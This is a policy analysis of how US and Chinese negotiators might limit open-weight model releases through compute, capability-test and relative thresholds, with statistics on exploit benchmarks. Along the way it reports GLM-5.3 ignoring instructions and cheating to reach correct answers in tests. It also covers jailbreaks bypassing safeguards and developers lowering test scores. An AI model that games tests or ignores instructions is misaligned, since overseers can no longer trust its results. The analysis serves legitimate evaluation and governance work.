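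The rule would have been the first US export control on model weights, according to Steptoe's *Trump Administration Charts New Path on AI Export Controls*. But on 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule and not enforce it in the meantime. So neither policy used 10^26 to limit open releases. A limit at that level would not have affected R1, which used a twenty-fifth as much compute.

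### Why inputs become a worse guide to danger

Developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less training. The estimates of how fast this happens differ widely:

- *The Price of Progress* (2025) finds that efficiency improves about threefold a year, judging by what it costs to run open models.
- *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) combines scores from many tests with data on training compute and gets about ninefold for the leading models.
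- Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, from February 2026, reviews earlier estimates and gives a best guess of tenfold.
- MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* looks at the models that reached each level of ability with the least compute.

The last column shows how long it would take, if each rate held steady, before a model trained with 10^24 FLOP could match the abilities of one trained with 10^26 FLOP.

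| Estimate | Yearly fall in compute needed | Years for a hundredfold fall |
|---|---|---|
| *The Price of Progress* | 3× | 4.2 |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | 9× (range 3–40×) | 2.1 |
| Epoch AI | 10× (80% interval 2–50×) | 2.0 |
| MIRI | 60× | 1.1 |

MIRI's method is the most relevant to a release limit, because a single open model trained with little compute can make an ability available to everyone. But the method fits trend lines to very few models, and Epoch AI warns that such lines sometimes give absurd estimates, including one in which the compute needed for the same ability falls 30,000-fold a year. A rate near tenfold seems a more reasonable working figure. At that rate, the two governments would have to cut a 10^26 limit to 10^25 after one year and 10^24 after two to keep blocking the same abilities.

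There is some evidence that algorithmic progress would weaken low compute limits less than high ones. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) compared older and newer model designs and found that the newer ones save much more compute in large training runs than in small ones. However, its experiments used at most about 10^18 FLOP, a millionth of the draft treaty's ban threshold, so the pattern may not hold at the scale of the proposed limits.

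The draft treaty would slow this erosion by banning research into more efficient training, which is a drastic step if the goal is only to limit the publication of weights. The head of the treaty's technical body could also change a compute limit immediately for up to thirty days, after which the United States and China would both have to approve the change.

Distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs, is a second way to get more ability from less compute. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) describes smaller models, built on Alibaba's Qwen2.5, that were trained on the outputs of DeepSeek's R1. One with 32 billion parameters scored 72.6 percent on a mathematics competition, compared with 79.8 percent for R1. About 4 billion tokens of output can be enough for this. By the formula, training the 32-billion-parameter model on that much text once would take about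 8 × 10^20 FLOP, less than a tenth of the draft treaty's monitoring threshold. A rule that counted only the latest training run would miss such a model, so the rule would have to add the compute used to train the original Qwen model, and perhaps R1's as well.

Distillation has limits. A 7-billion-parameter student scored only 55.5 percent on the same competition, and Epoch AI doubts that a model a hundred times smaller than its teacher could keep the same broad range of abilities. It roughly estimates that distillation cuts the compute needed several-fold.

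These savings also mean that a compute limit would affect the two countries unequally. Epoch AI estimates that R1 took 4 × 10^24 FLOP to train. It guesses that OpenAI's o1, which R1 nearly matched on some tests, took about ten times as much. On those figures, a release limit of 10^25 FLOP would have let DeepSeek publish R1 but stopped OpenAI from publishing o1. American negotiators would surely notice that their companies, which have more chips, would reach the limit first.

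Post-training, the further training that turns a raw language model into a useful assistant or problem-solver, also complicates the count because it can add a great deal of ability for relatively little compute. Epoch AI (2025) reported that GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5, an earlier and generally weaker model. Other people can also continue post-training an open model after its release, and a figure calculated on release day cannot include that later work.

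Finally, users can get more out of a finished model by using more compute when they run it, such as by letting it reason for longer or having it try a problem many times and keeping the best answer. *Beyond Training* (2026) suggests that an ability which takes 10^26 FLOP of training in a model that answers in one pass may take only 10^24 in one that uses these methods. But *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) argues that a model at the level of GPT-4 is unlikely to make good use of 100,000 times its usual running compute. With open weights, the person who downloads the model decides how much running compute to use, and the developer cannot cap it.

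### Using compute to decide what to test

These objections weaken the case for a ban more than the case for a rule that uses compute to decide which models need testing. *Beyond Training* recommends keeping compute thresholds as a "pre-screen" that picks out models likely to be highly capable. Existing laws use them in roughly this way. The European Union's AI Act, for instance, uses a threshold of 10^25 FLOP to decide which models carry extra obligations.

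The two governments could set a testing line quite low, because the developer of a harmless model that crossed it would lose only some time and the price of a test, whereas a ban would block the release. The imagined model, at 9 × 10^24 FLOP, would need a test under a 10^24 line, but its developer could still publish it if the results were reassuring. The number of tests looks manageable, at least at first, since Scher and colleagues counted between 50 and 100 models above 10^24 FLOP in mid-2025. That number will keep growing, though, because the compute used to train the largest models has been rising about fivefold a year, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026).

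*Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* suggests using two training-compute thresholds. One would cover every model above 10^26 FLOP, and a lower one, perhaps at 10^24, would cover only models with post-training that lets them benefit from large amounts of compute during use. Most leading models now have such training, so the lower threshold would apply to them.

A testing threshold based on compute or size can still miss a dangerous model that falls below it, most likely a small distilled one. The governments could also require a test for any model trained largely on the outputs of a model above the threshold. But such training would be hard to prove from the weights alone, and a developer in a hurry to publish would have good reason not to disclose it.

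## Limits set by tests of dangerous capabilities

A compute threshold can identify the models worth testing, but a capability threshold makes release depend on the test results. Officials first choose a harm they want to prevent, such as cyberattacks, biological weapons or loss of human control over AI. They then choose tasks that stand in for that harm, since letting a model cause the real harm would be an unacceptable test. Evaluators elicit the model's best performance on those tasks and compare it with an agreed cut-off, and whoever controls releases permits or blocks publication. The two governments would have to agree on every step, and a small difference at any step can reverse the decision.

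### From a harm to a set of tasks

Hacking is the easiest of the three harms to test, because evaluators can have a model attack a copy of real software and see whether the attack works. But they still have to decide which part of an attack to measure. Epoch AI explains that an attacker has to find a weakness and then build an exploit, a program that takes advantage of it. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) identifies the second ability as what worried Anthropic most about Claude Mythos Preview. The model could turn flaws into small footholds and then join them into a complete attack.

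A test that measured only whether a model can find vulnerabilities would have missed most of this change. Anthropic's earlier model Opus 4.6 was good at finding them, but when Anthropic had it attack the Firefox browser, it produced working exploits only twice in several hundred attempts. Mythos Preview produced 181. Huang Li's proposed negative list would treat the two models alike because it would cover any model that can find vulnerabilities.

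ExploitBench, the set of 41 Chrome flaws on which the British and American institutes tested Kimi K3, mainly tests whether a model can build exploits. Evaluators give the model the flaw, so it does not have to find one. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University divided the task into stages of increasing control over the browser. In the early stages, the model makes the browser's code engine crash. It then reads and writes memory it should not be able to reach, takes control of the order in which the program runs, and finally runs code of its own choosing.

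ExploitBench gives a model partial credit for incomplete attacks. UK AISI and CAISI gave Kimi K3 a score of 32 percent, compared with 24 percent for GLM-5.2, although Kimi K3 never completed an attack. A US–China limit of 30 percent on ExploitBench would therefore block the release of Kimi K3 if it applied to the overall score, but permit it if it applied to the share of attacks completed.

Longer simulations come closer to real crime. The corporate network on which the institutes tested Kimi K3 has about 20 machines and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours to break into. But it has no defenders, setting off alarms doesn't count against the model, and the designers put in a route that works. A model that completes it can probably break into a small, badly protected company, but the result is much weaker evidence that it could break into a bank.

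How far behind an open model appears also depends on whether it is tested on short, narrow tasks or long attack simulations. UK AISI found that GLM-5.2, published in June 2026, performed about as well as Opus 4.6, from February, on the narrow tasks, but only about as well as Opus 4.5, from the previous November, on the simulations. A limit set at the level of Opus 4.6 would therefore have applied to GLM-5.2 if it were based on the narrow tasks, but not if it were based on the simulations.

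Tasks also become less useful for comparing models as the models improve. Epoch AI gathered about fifteen hacking benchmarks to see how large an advance Mythos Preview was, and found that models scored so close to the maximum on some of them that the results hid a large gap between models. Two models that score 95 and 97 percent may differ greatly on harder tasks. An agreement would need a way to replace its tasks every few months, and each replacement would reopen the argument about where to set the cut-off.

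Biology is harder to test because evaluators cannot ask a novice to make a pathogen with a model's help. They mostly rely on questions about laboratory work and on exercises in planning or correcting a procedure. A model may do well on these and still be of little use to someone who has never handled a cell culture. Test results can also mix up a model's ability with its willingness to answer. CAISI reported that GLM-5.2 blocked fewer sensitive biological questions than the American models CAISI compared it with. This finding describes the model's safeguards but doesn't show how good its answers were.

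Evaluators have even less evidence for setting a limit based on loss of control. They can test whether a model deceives its operators, tries to copy itself or can do AI research without help, but nobody knows what score on such tests would precede a real loss of control. In October 2026 the security research firm Irregular found that GLM-5.3 repeatedly ignored instructions, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026). Ignoring instructions in a test is a bad sign, but it is much less serious than escaping human control. If the governments want a threshold they can apply soon, hacking is the obvious first capability to use.

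### Getting the best performance out of a model

A limit is meant to cover what a determined user could achieve, so evaluators have to try as hard as that user would. A single failed attempt is weak evidence that a model lacks an ability. Kimi K3 completed the simulated network attack in one of ten tries. If its true success rate was one in ten, all ten tries would fail about 35 percent of the time (0.9^10), and evaluators would miss the ability. At that rate, a criminal who can pay for fifty tries would almost certainly succeed at least once.

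A score of zero, such as Kimi K3's 0 out of 41 on the top level of ExploitBench, can mislead in the same way. If the 41 failures were independent, the true success rate could still be as high as about 7 percent, at the usual 95 percent confidence level.

Scores can also come out too high. Irregular tested GLM-5.3 and found that it cheated to get correct answers (Pogorelec, 2026, *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers*). An evaluator who looked only at the final answers would have credited the model with skills it had not used. To catch this, someone has to read the record of what the model did, which takes time when a test produces hundreds of long transcripts.

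A developer who wants to publish a model's weights has an incentive to make it score low, whereas an attacker would try to get the most out of it. The developer could give the model too little time, poor tools or too few attempts, and report a score that is accurate for those conditions but understates what the model can do. An agreement would therefore have to set the number of attempts, the tools and the computing budget as well as the tasks. It would need details such as the institutes' limit of 100 million tokens for each attempt on the simulated network.

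### Why open models need testing without their safeguards

Evaluators can reasonably test a closed model together with its safeguards, and officials can let a developer deploy a closed model that has dangerous capabilities if its safeguards are strong enough.

Downloading an open model does not provide most of that protection. In an August 2026 wire report, Baptista and Chen listed the layers Z.ai had added to GLM-5.3: systems to screen risky requests, monitoring of the model's work, and training to reject malicious tasks. Of these, the downloaded file includes only the effects of the training.

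That training often failed even before anyone altered the weights. Fasano and colleagues used simple techniques to get past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64 and 100 percent of the time, while the same techniques failed against Anthropic's own safeguarded models. Anthropic has an interest in this comparison because it sells closed models in competition with Z.ai. But the result hardly affects a release threshold, since users could have retrained GLM-5.3 even if every attempt had failed. CAISI likewise warns that users could retrain GLM-5.2, which looked somewhat harder to trick than other Chinese open models.

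When the British and American institutes compared Kimi K3 with closed American models, they turned off the American models' outer safeguards to measure the most those models could do. A release threshold would need to apply the same rule to every model. It would also need to account for abilities that people with the weights could add, as well as refusals they could remove.

### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

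In 2025, before publishing its open-weight model gpt-oss, OpenAI ran a worst-case fine-tuning test, in which evaluators retrain a model to bring out its most dangerous abilities before deciding whether to release it. This is the clearest public example of such a test. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) call the method malicious fine-tuning in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*.

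The researchers trained gpt-oss separately for biology and hacking. For biology, they collected tasks related to creating biological threats and trained the model on them by reinforcement learning, in which a model practises and is rewarded for good results. They let it browse the web during these tasks. For hacking, they trained it on "capture the flag" challenges, in which the player breaks into a system to find a hidden piece of text, and let it write and run code over many steps. They then ran OpenAI's tests for severe risks on the retrained versions and on other open and closed models.

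The retrained gpt-oss did worse than o3, a closed OpenAI model. OpenAI had already judged that o3 fell short of "High", the level in both fields at which its own rules require strong safeguards before release. So the reasoning ran:

retrained gpt-oss < o3 < High

gpt-oss may have slightly increased the biology capabilities available from open models, but it did not substantially advance the frontier. This comparison concerns marginal risk, the danger a release adds beyond what people can already get. Wallace and colleagues say the results contributed to OpenAI's decision to release the model.

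This estimate is a much better basis for a release decision than a test of the model as shipped. OpenAI probably trains models more skilfully than nearly any criminal group could, so for attackers in 2025 the estimate was more likely too high than too low. It is less reliable for later years, because attackers can use training methods, data and tools that appear after the release, and the developer cannot undo the release when they do.

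The comparison with o3 also gave OpenAI an easy answer that later developers won't have. Such a comparison works only if a known model is stronger than the candidate and safely below the limit. Once the best closed models exceed the limit, a weaker candidate could be on either side of it, and evaluators will have to measure its distance from the limit directly.

An agreement would also have to specify how much retraining to assume. Evaluators could learn what a hobbyist could do with a small retraining budget, but they would need several million dollars to learn what a state or a large criminal group could do. A state that could spend that much may have its own models anyway, which is an argument for basing the budget on what well-funded criminals could spend. Testing a large model would still be expensive, and evaluators would need a team able to do the training.

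Tests in 2026 have been less demanding. The institutes' assessment of Kimi K3 describes no retraining, and CAISI's tests of GLM-5.2's safeguards measured only whether prompts could bypass them. These results are best read as lower bounds on the capabilities a skilled user could get from the weights.

### Whether safeguards survive retraining

If developers could build safeguards that survived retraining, models would score lower on worst-case tests and more of them could pass. Attempts to build such safeguards have had mixed results. In *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2025), Qi and colleagues re-examined methods meant to make models resist harmful retraining. They found that small changes to the test setup could make the protection look much weaker. A safeguard that withstands the retraining its developers tried may therefore fail against other retraining.

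Leaving dangerous knowledge out of the training data seems to work better than teaching a model to withhold it. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues trained models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on text from which they had filtered material useful for biological weapons. The models resisted retraining on up to 300 million tokens of such material, more than ten times as much as models protected by earlier methods could, and were no worse at unrelated tasks. But a filtered model could still use the missing information when someone supplied it, for example through a search tool.

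The models in that study were tiny by the standards of 2026. Filtering may also work less well for hacking, because building an exploit draws on the same understanding of software that makes a model a good programmer, whereas knowledge of a particular pathogen is fairly separate from the rest of biology. Consistent with this, Moonshot's precautions lowered Kimi K3.1 Pro's score on the company's own cyber test by less than ten percentage points.

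A release test should count data filtering as a safeguard only to the extent that it still limits a model's dangerous capabilities after evaluators have tried to teach the model what was filtered out. For now, it is sensible to assume that refusal training provides no protection.

### GLM-5.3 and a cut-off at 13 percent

GLM-5.3 is an example of a model that came close to a limit on dangerous capabilities. Z.ai released it on 14 August 2026 without the weights. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that the company was withholding them for two weeks to test and strengthen its safety controls, because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws. Z.ai said these abilities had advanced faster than it expected during post-training. It then published the weights of the 320-billion-parameter model under a permissive licence.

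CAISI assessed GLM-5.3 in September. It was the strongest open model for hacking among those CAISI had evaluated, and across several benchmarks it was about four months behind the leading American models, according to EconoTimes' *China Proposes AI Cyber Export Controls as GLM-5.3 Weights Go Public* (2026). Barry's estimate of six to seven months is based on a different combination of tests. In Irregular's tests, GLM-5.3 completed 3 of 13 multi-stage attacks at least once, the best result Irregular had recorded for an openly available model. Japan's AI Safety Institute found it more than twice as good as its predecessor at developing attack code, as reported in 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026).

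In Anthropic's comparison on ExploitBench, GLM-5.3 built a complete exploit in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 56 of 410. On a separate set of 100 tasks, GLM-5.3 took full control of a program's flow in 4 percent of trials and Mythos Preview in 6 percent.

Suppose the two governments had agreed that no one may publish a model that succeeds in more than 13 percent of attempts. GLM-5.3, at 12.2 percent, could go out. Mythos Preview, at 13.7 percent, could not. Six successes separate them, and chance alone could easily produce a gap of that size. If each attempt is independent, the standard error of a success rate p measured over n attempts is:

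SE = √(p(1 − p)/n)

For GLM-5.3 this gives a standard error of 1.6 percentage points, so the 95 percent range for its true rate is about 9.0 to 15.4 percent. The range for Mythos Preview is about 10.3 to 17.0 percent. Both ranges include the cut-off. If the true rates equaled the measured ones, GLM-5.3 would score above the cut-off in about three out of ten repeat tests, and Mythos Preview would score below it in more than a third.

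The attempts are probably not independent, which makes matters worse. The 410 attempts are presumably ten at each of the 41 flaws, and a model that has exploited a flaw once is likely to manage it again. Statisticians handle this by working out how many independent attempts the data are worth:

effective n = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

Here m is the number of attempts per flaw, and ρ measures how alike the attempts at one flaw are, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical). With m = 10 and an illustrative ρ of 0.5, the 410 attempts give about as much information as 75 independent ones. GLM-5.3's range would then be roughly 5 to 20 percent. This wider range is the right one for officials who care about browser flaws in general rather than just these 41.

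More testing only slowly improves evaluators' ability to detect small gaps. They would need about 8,200 independent attempts per model, twenty times as many as Anthropic made, to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a true gap as small as the one Anthropic measured.

The governments could instead permit a release only if the whole 95 percent range lies below the limit. With a limit of 13 percent and 410 independent attempts, a model could have at most 41 successes, or 10 percent. Both GLM-5.3 and Mythos Preview would fail. This rule would block some models that are actually below the limit, but a government can reverse that mistake later. It would also give developers a reason to run more attempts, since more data would narrow the range.

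Another option is to set the limit at a success rate that few models are likely to score near. Success at building complete exploits has risen in jumps, as it did between Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview. A limit of 5 percent would have caught GLM-5.3, with almost no risk of the model scoring below the limit by chance, assuming the attempts were independent. But because of these jumps, one of a developer's models could score far below the limit and the next far above it, so evaluators would have to test every major release.

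Even a well-chosen numerical limit is of little use until both sides agree on what to count. The table shows results from the same benchmark. Z.ai published the 54.4 and 78.0 percent figures, and Baptista and Chen reported them.

| Model | Source of the figure | What it counts | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | UK AISI and CAISI | Overall score | 24% |
| Kimi K3 | UK AISI and CAISI | Overall score | 32% |
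| Kimi K3 | UK AISI and CAISI | Flaws on which it ran its own code | 0 of 41 |
| GLM-5.3 | Z.ai | Overall score | 54.4% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Z.ai | Overall score | 78.0% |
| GLM-5.3 | Anthropic | Attempts that gave a complete exploit | 50 of 410 (12.2%) |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Anthropic | Attempts that gave a complete exploit | 56 of 410 (13.7%) |

GLM-5.3 thus has two results on the same benchmark, 54.4 percent and 12.2 percent. A third measure would be the share of flaws it exploited at least once, which is probably more relevant for an attacker who can keep trying. With ten attempts per flaw, its 50 successes could have come from as few as 5 of the 41 flaws or from all of them, so that share could be anywhere from 12 to 100 percent.

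CAISI's combined score avoids some of these problems. It pools many tasks and accounts for their difficulty, so one lucky result matters less. An increase of 400 points means ten times the odds of solving a task. A model that solves a task 10 percent of the time (odds of 1 to 9) would solve it about 53 percent of the time (10 to 9) with 400 more points. But the score is harder to explain to a minister, because no number of points corresponds to a concrete attack.

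### Deciding on release

A score above the cut-off would rule out releasing a model's weights only if the governments agreed that it should. Fasano and colleagues, who criticise Z.ai for weak safeguards, accept that GLM-5.3 can also help people secure their systems. Z.ai made this its main argument, saying that open-source maintainers and small security teams should have advanced defensive tools, rather than a few closed-model companies controlling them. An exploit test cannot measure that benefit, because a defender checking whether a flaw is serious needs much the same skill as an attacker using it.

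A developer can delay a release to give defenders time to fix flaws the model finds. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, from DeepLearning.AI, contrasts Z.ai, which evaluated its model with vetted security partners for two weeks, with OpenAI and Anthropic, which have a lasting requirement that organisations register before using their most capable hacking models. Two weeks is enough to fix some of the flaws, but probably not many, since many organisations take longer than that to install a patch.

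Z.ai's wait was also shorter than an official test has usually taken. CAISI (2026) completed its assessment of GLM-5.2 on 8 July, 22 days after the model came out, and published its assessment of GLM-5.3 about three weeks after the weights were available. The joint test of Kimi K3 took a week, but it was preliminary and covered only a selection of tasks. A rule that required worst-case retraining before release would need a longer wait than Z.ai's, perhaps a month or two, and that delay would matter to developers because their rivals release models every few weeks.

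### American and Chinese frameworks

Developers and officials in both countries have already listed the AI capabilities that worry them. Their lists are the closest thing to a draft of a shared capability threshold, although nobody wrote them for that purpose.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025) covers biological and chemical weapons, hacking, and AI that improves itself. A model is "High" in biology if it gives people with basic technical training meaningful help in creating a known threat. It is "High" in hacking if it removes bottlenecks to large-scale attacks, for instance by automating whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets. The May 2025 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* had formal thresholds for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and for automated AI research, but none for hacking.

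Meta's *Frontier AI Framework* (February 2025) is more directly relevant, because Meta was then the leading American publisher of open weights. Meta said it would not release a model that would significantly help someone carry out one of the catastrophes listed in the framework, such as an automated break-in to a well-protected corporate network. Only a small research team would have access to such a model.

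The state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory and the Beijing consultancy Concordia AI published the *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* in July 2025. It sets a yellow line and a red line for each danger it covers, including hacking, biological and chemical weapons, large-scale manipulation and loss of control. It calls for stronger safeguards and controlled deployment when a model crosses a yellow line, and for suspending deployment or development when a model crosses a red line.

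Chinese standards and cybersecurity bodies issued the *AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0* in September 2025 under the guidance of the country's internet regulator. It covers cyberattacks, loss of human control and misuse of knowledge about weapons, along with many social and economic risks. It proposes grading risks by how people use a system, how capable it is and how widely it is deployed. The framework is not legally binding and does not specify test scores.

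| Framework | Main severe dangers | What follows at the line | Treatment of open weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Biological and chemical weapons, hacking, AI self-improvement | Strong safeguards before release | Applied to gpt-oss after retraining |
| Anthropic (May 2025) | Weapons of mass destruction, automated AI research | Stronger safeguards and security | Aims to keep weights from theft |
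| Meta | Hacking, biological and chemical weapons | No release | Written while Meta published its main models |
| Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI | Hacking, biological and chemical weapons, manipulation, loss of control | Yellow: controlled deployment; red: suspension | No separate line |
| Framework 2.0 | Weapons knowledge, cyberattacks, loss of control, many others | Measures matched to the grade of risk | Warns that open release can spread flaws and ease misuse |

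Almost all the frameworks cover hacking and biological weapons, and documents from both countries address AI that humans might fail to control. Negotiators would therefore not have to start by persuading each other that these dangers exist. The frameworks also set a level of danger at which a developer adds protection, and most set a higher level at which the developer stops.

For open weights, the distinction between the two levels largely disappears. A company with a closed model at OpenAI's "High" level can add filters and account checks and then release it. Those measures do not protect published weights, so "High" amounts to a ban on publishing unless the developer finds a safeguard that survives retraining. The yellow line in the Shanghai framework has the same effect because it calls for controlled deployment. A mutual threshold could therefore be set at the lower of the two levels,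 and both countries could still sell access to models well above it.

But the frameworks do not supply the number. Their lines are descriptions of harm, and experts can disagree about whether a test result meets them. GLM-5.3 builds a complete browser exploit in about one attempt in eight when it is given the flaw. One evaluator might say that this removes a bottleneck to large-scale attacks, while another might say that real targets have defenders and patched software. Reassuring results can also go out of date quickly. In July 2025 the Shanghai laboratory reported that none of the American or Chinese models it had evaluated had crossed even the yellow line for hacking, but Anthropic announced Mythos Preview nine months later.

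## Limits tied to what is already public

A relative threshold compares a new model with those already public. A developer may publish a model's weights if an equally capable model is already open, but must withhold anything stronger. The two governments would only need to agree on which of two models is stronger, not on how much hacking skill is too much. The limit would rise automatically as public models improved.

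### The marginal-risk argument

The reasoning behind such a rule is that a release adds little danger if attackers can already download something just as good. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) made the best-known version of this argument in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*. They asked how much open models add to the risk of deliberate misuse, compared with closed models or older technology such as web search. For example, an open model can give accurate information about dangerous pathogens, but so can the internet.

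Kapoor and colleagues' method has six steps. An analyst names the threat and the likely attackers, estimates the existing risk, describes the existing defences, looks for evidence of what open models add to that risk, asks how easily new defences could cope, and states the remaining uncertainties. Kapoor and colleagues checked seven earlier studies of misuse against these steps and found six of the studies incomplete.

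They also found that open models considerably increased the risk of fake sexual images, because people without special skills could use them to make images of a specific person. The models added little risk from automated searches for software flaws, because attackers already had tools for that and defenders could use the models too. This second finding depended on two assumptions, that defenders would keep better access to the best tools and that stronger models would not greatly change the balance between attack and defence. Both look doubtful since GLM-5.3, so the 2024 finding on hacking is out of date even if the method is sound.

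The result also depends on the baseline. For a release threshold, the relevant baseline is the set of weights already public. The US National Telecommunications and Information Administration used it in *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024). The agency counted a risk from open models as marginal only if it exceeded the risk from closed models, from other technology, and from weights already released. The last condition is close to a relative threshold. The agency included it because a restriction works best before a capability is openly available.

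By that baseline, GLM-5.3 would have failed a relative threshold for hacking in August 2026 because it was stronger than earlier open models, but an equally strong model published in October would have passed.

Neither work recommends such a rule. Kapoor and colleagues caution that their method does not weigh the benefits of a release against its risks, or account for unforeseen dangers. NTIA concluded that the evidence in 2024 did not justify restricting weights but did not rule out doing so later.

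### Small steps add up

NTIA also warned that the existence of unsafe models does not make it wise to release another that is equally unsafe. One reason is that two models with the same score can differ in other ways that matter to a criminal, such as running cost. A model that costs a fortieth as much to run allows forty times as many attempts for the same money.

A more serious problem is that a series of small increases can make a large one. Suppose the rule tolerates a release up to 100 points above the best open model on CAISI's combined scale, where 400 points mean ten times the odds of solving a task. Each permitted release can then multiply the odds by:

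10^(100/400) ≈ 1.8

If the best open model solves a certain attack task 10 percent of the time, the next could solve it 16 percent of the time, and the ones after that 26, 38 and 53 percent. Each release would look like only a small improvement on the one before. But with a release every six weeks, the success rate would rise from 10 to 53 percent in less than half a year.

A rule with no tolerance would prevent this if tests were exact. But Anthropic's browser-exploit comparison could not reliably separate GLM-5.3 from Claude Mythos Preview. If officials could block only models they had shown to be stronger than the best open one, they could not use this result to block the release of Mythos Preview's weights. Mythos Preview would then become the baseline for the next release.

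The governments could require the developer to prove that its model was no stronger than the best open model already public. They could also compare every release with the best open model available when they signed the agreement. That would stop the threshold from rising, but it would turn a relative threshold into a fixed ceiling, defined by a model instead of a number.

Finding the best public capability is also harder than finding the best single model. According to R Street Institute's *Model Panic*, the security firms Vidoc and Aisle ran many older open models in parallel and got results comparable to Mythos Preview's on the same code. If so, the public baseline in spring 2026 was higher than any one open model's score suggested, and a threshold set relative to that baseline should have permitted more. However, Mythos Preview's larger advance was in exploiting flaws, and the firms' result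 seems to have been mainly about finding them, since Aisle compared its models to detectives searching for clues.

### The parity idea of July 2026

A one-sided version of the relative threshold came up in Washington in July 2026, when The Washington Post reported on discussions about making it easier for American companies to publish weights up to the level of the leading Chinese open models. The idea is attractive because holding back an American model at that level protects nobody, since an attacker can use the Chinese one, and it leaves American developers further behind.

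The administration was divided at the time. On 15 July, Semafor's *White House not ruling out action on open-source AI models* (2026) reported that firms including Reflection AI, an American developer of open models, had pitched the administration a new framework for such models. Days later, Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026) described renewed pressure from national security officials to drive Chinese open models out of the American market. The two approaches fit together poorly, because a ban would keep American companies from using Chinese models but would not take the weights away from attackers, so the parity level would not change.

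The parity idea does not seem to have become policy. The United States had no legal limit on publishing weights, so there was little to ease beyond the voluntary review that President Trump had ordered in June. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that on 4 August the White House exempted open models from that review. The exemption did not depend on what Chinese companies had published, so it gave American developers more freedom than parity would have.

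The exemption may not be permanent. Xinhua's *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026) reported that open models might face review later if they made a breakthrough in capability. If officials measured that breakthrough against other open models, this would be something like a relative threshold. The Daily Signal's *SCOOP* (2026) reported on 5 August that the administration was already considering extending the framework to open models.

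An article in Tech Policy Press objected that the exemption made no sense for Meta, which offered Muse Spark 1.1 only through an API but planned to publish the weights of version 1.2. Version 1.2 would escape a review meant for version 1.1 because Meta was giving up control of the newer model. A parity rule would avoid this mistake, since a developer would have to test a model to show that it was below the Chinese level.

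### One cap or two

The effect of a relative threshold depends on who has to follow it. In a hypothetical example, the best closed model scores 72 on a capability scale, the best Chinese open model 60 and the best American open model 54. The table shows the highest level each country's developers could publish under four rules: at these starting levels, after a Chinese company publishes a model at 66, and after a French company then publishes one at 70.

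| Rule | Today | After the Chinese release | After the French release |
|---|---|---|---|
| US may match China's best | US 60, China no limit | US 66, China no limit | US 66, China no limit |
| Each may match the other's best | US 60, China 54 | US 66, China 54 | US 66, China 54 |
| Both may match the best open model anywhere | Both 60 | Both 66 | Both 70 |
| Fixed ceiling | Both 60 | Both 60 | Both 60 |

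The first rule, the parity idea, keeps American companies from raising the level of open models. Every stronger Chinese release still raises that level, and the American cap with it, so the rule ensures only that the United States is never the first to raise it.

If each country may match but not exceed the other's best public model, an American company can publish a model at 60, and Chinese companies can then publish models up to 60. Neither side can go higher after that, so open models stay at today's level for as long as both governments comply.

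This limit would bind both sides, and the negotiators would not have to choose a number. It would be awkward for Beijing at first, though, because Chinese developers lead in open models and would have to wait for an American company to catch up before publishing even another model at 60. Letting both sides match the best open model anywhere would remove that imbalance.

The freeze would be fragile under either version. In the table, the Chinese release at 66 breaks both mutual rules, yet it immediately raises the American cap to 66. Once an American company publishes at that level, China's limit also rises to 66. A government's breach would therefore become legal within months. The negotiators could refuse to count models published in breach, but they would then be limiting their own companies to models weaker than one anyone can download, which is pointless according to the marginal-risk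 argument.

Releases from countries outside the agreement create the same problem without anyone violating it. If a French developer releases the strongest public model and the rule counts it, the cap rises for both the United States and China. If the rule doesn't count it, American and Chinese developers can release only weaker models. Users can also raise the public level by retraining a released model to make it stronger.

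A fixed ceiling avoids these ratchets in principle. But after the release of a model at 70, companies in both countries would press their governments to abandon a ceiling of 60, and the governments would struggle to explain what the ceiling still protected.

### A ceiling or a delay

The parity idea would work much like a delay. Chinese open models trail the best closed American ones by some months, so an American company allowed to match them could release a model about as capable as the best closed models were that many months earlier. The length of the delay would depend on how fast Chinese developers progress, which they might do partly by copying American models. In the same month as the parity discussions, the White House accused Moonshot of distilling American technology, according to Axios' *AI+ Government* (2026).

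The two governments could instead set the delay themselves. Developers could publish weights only after a closed model with the same abilities had been in use for a fixed number of months. Defenders with access to the closed model would use that time to find and repair weaknesses. AISI already treats the gap between open and closed models as time to prepare, though no rule guarantees how long the gap will last.

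A delay becomes less restrictive than a ceiling as AI advances. If the best closed model on the imagined scale improves by two points a month, it will reach 96 in a year. A fixed ceiling would hold open models at 60, while a seven-month delay would let developers publish models scoring up to 82. The ceiling gives lasting protection if the dangerous level is 60, but users of open models fall further behind users of closed ones every month.

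Whether a delay holds anything back depends on how far open models already trail:

extra wait = delay − existing lag (or zero, if the lag is longer)

The table applies this formula to the current estimates. For Kimi K3.1 Pro it uses Raschka's figure on the day the weights came out.

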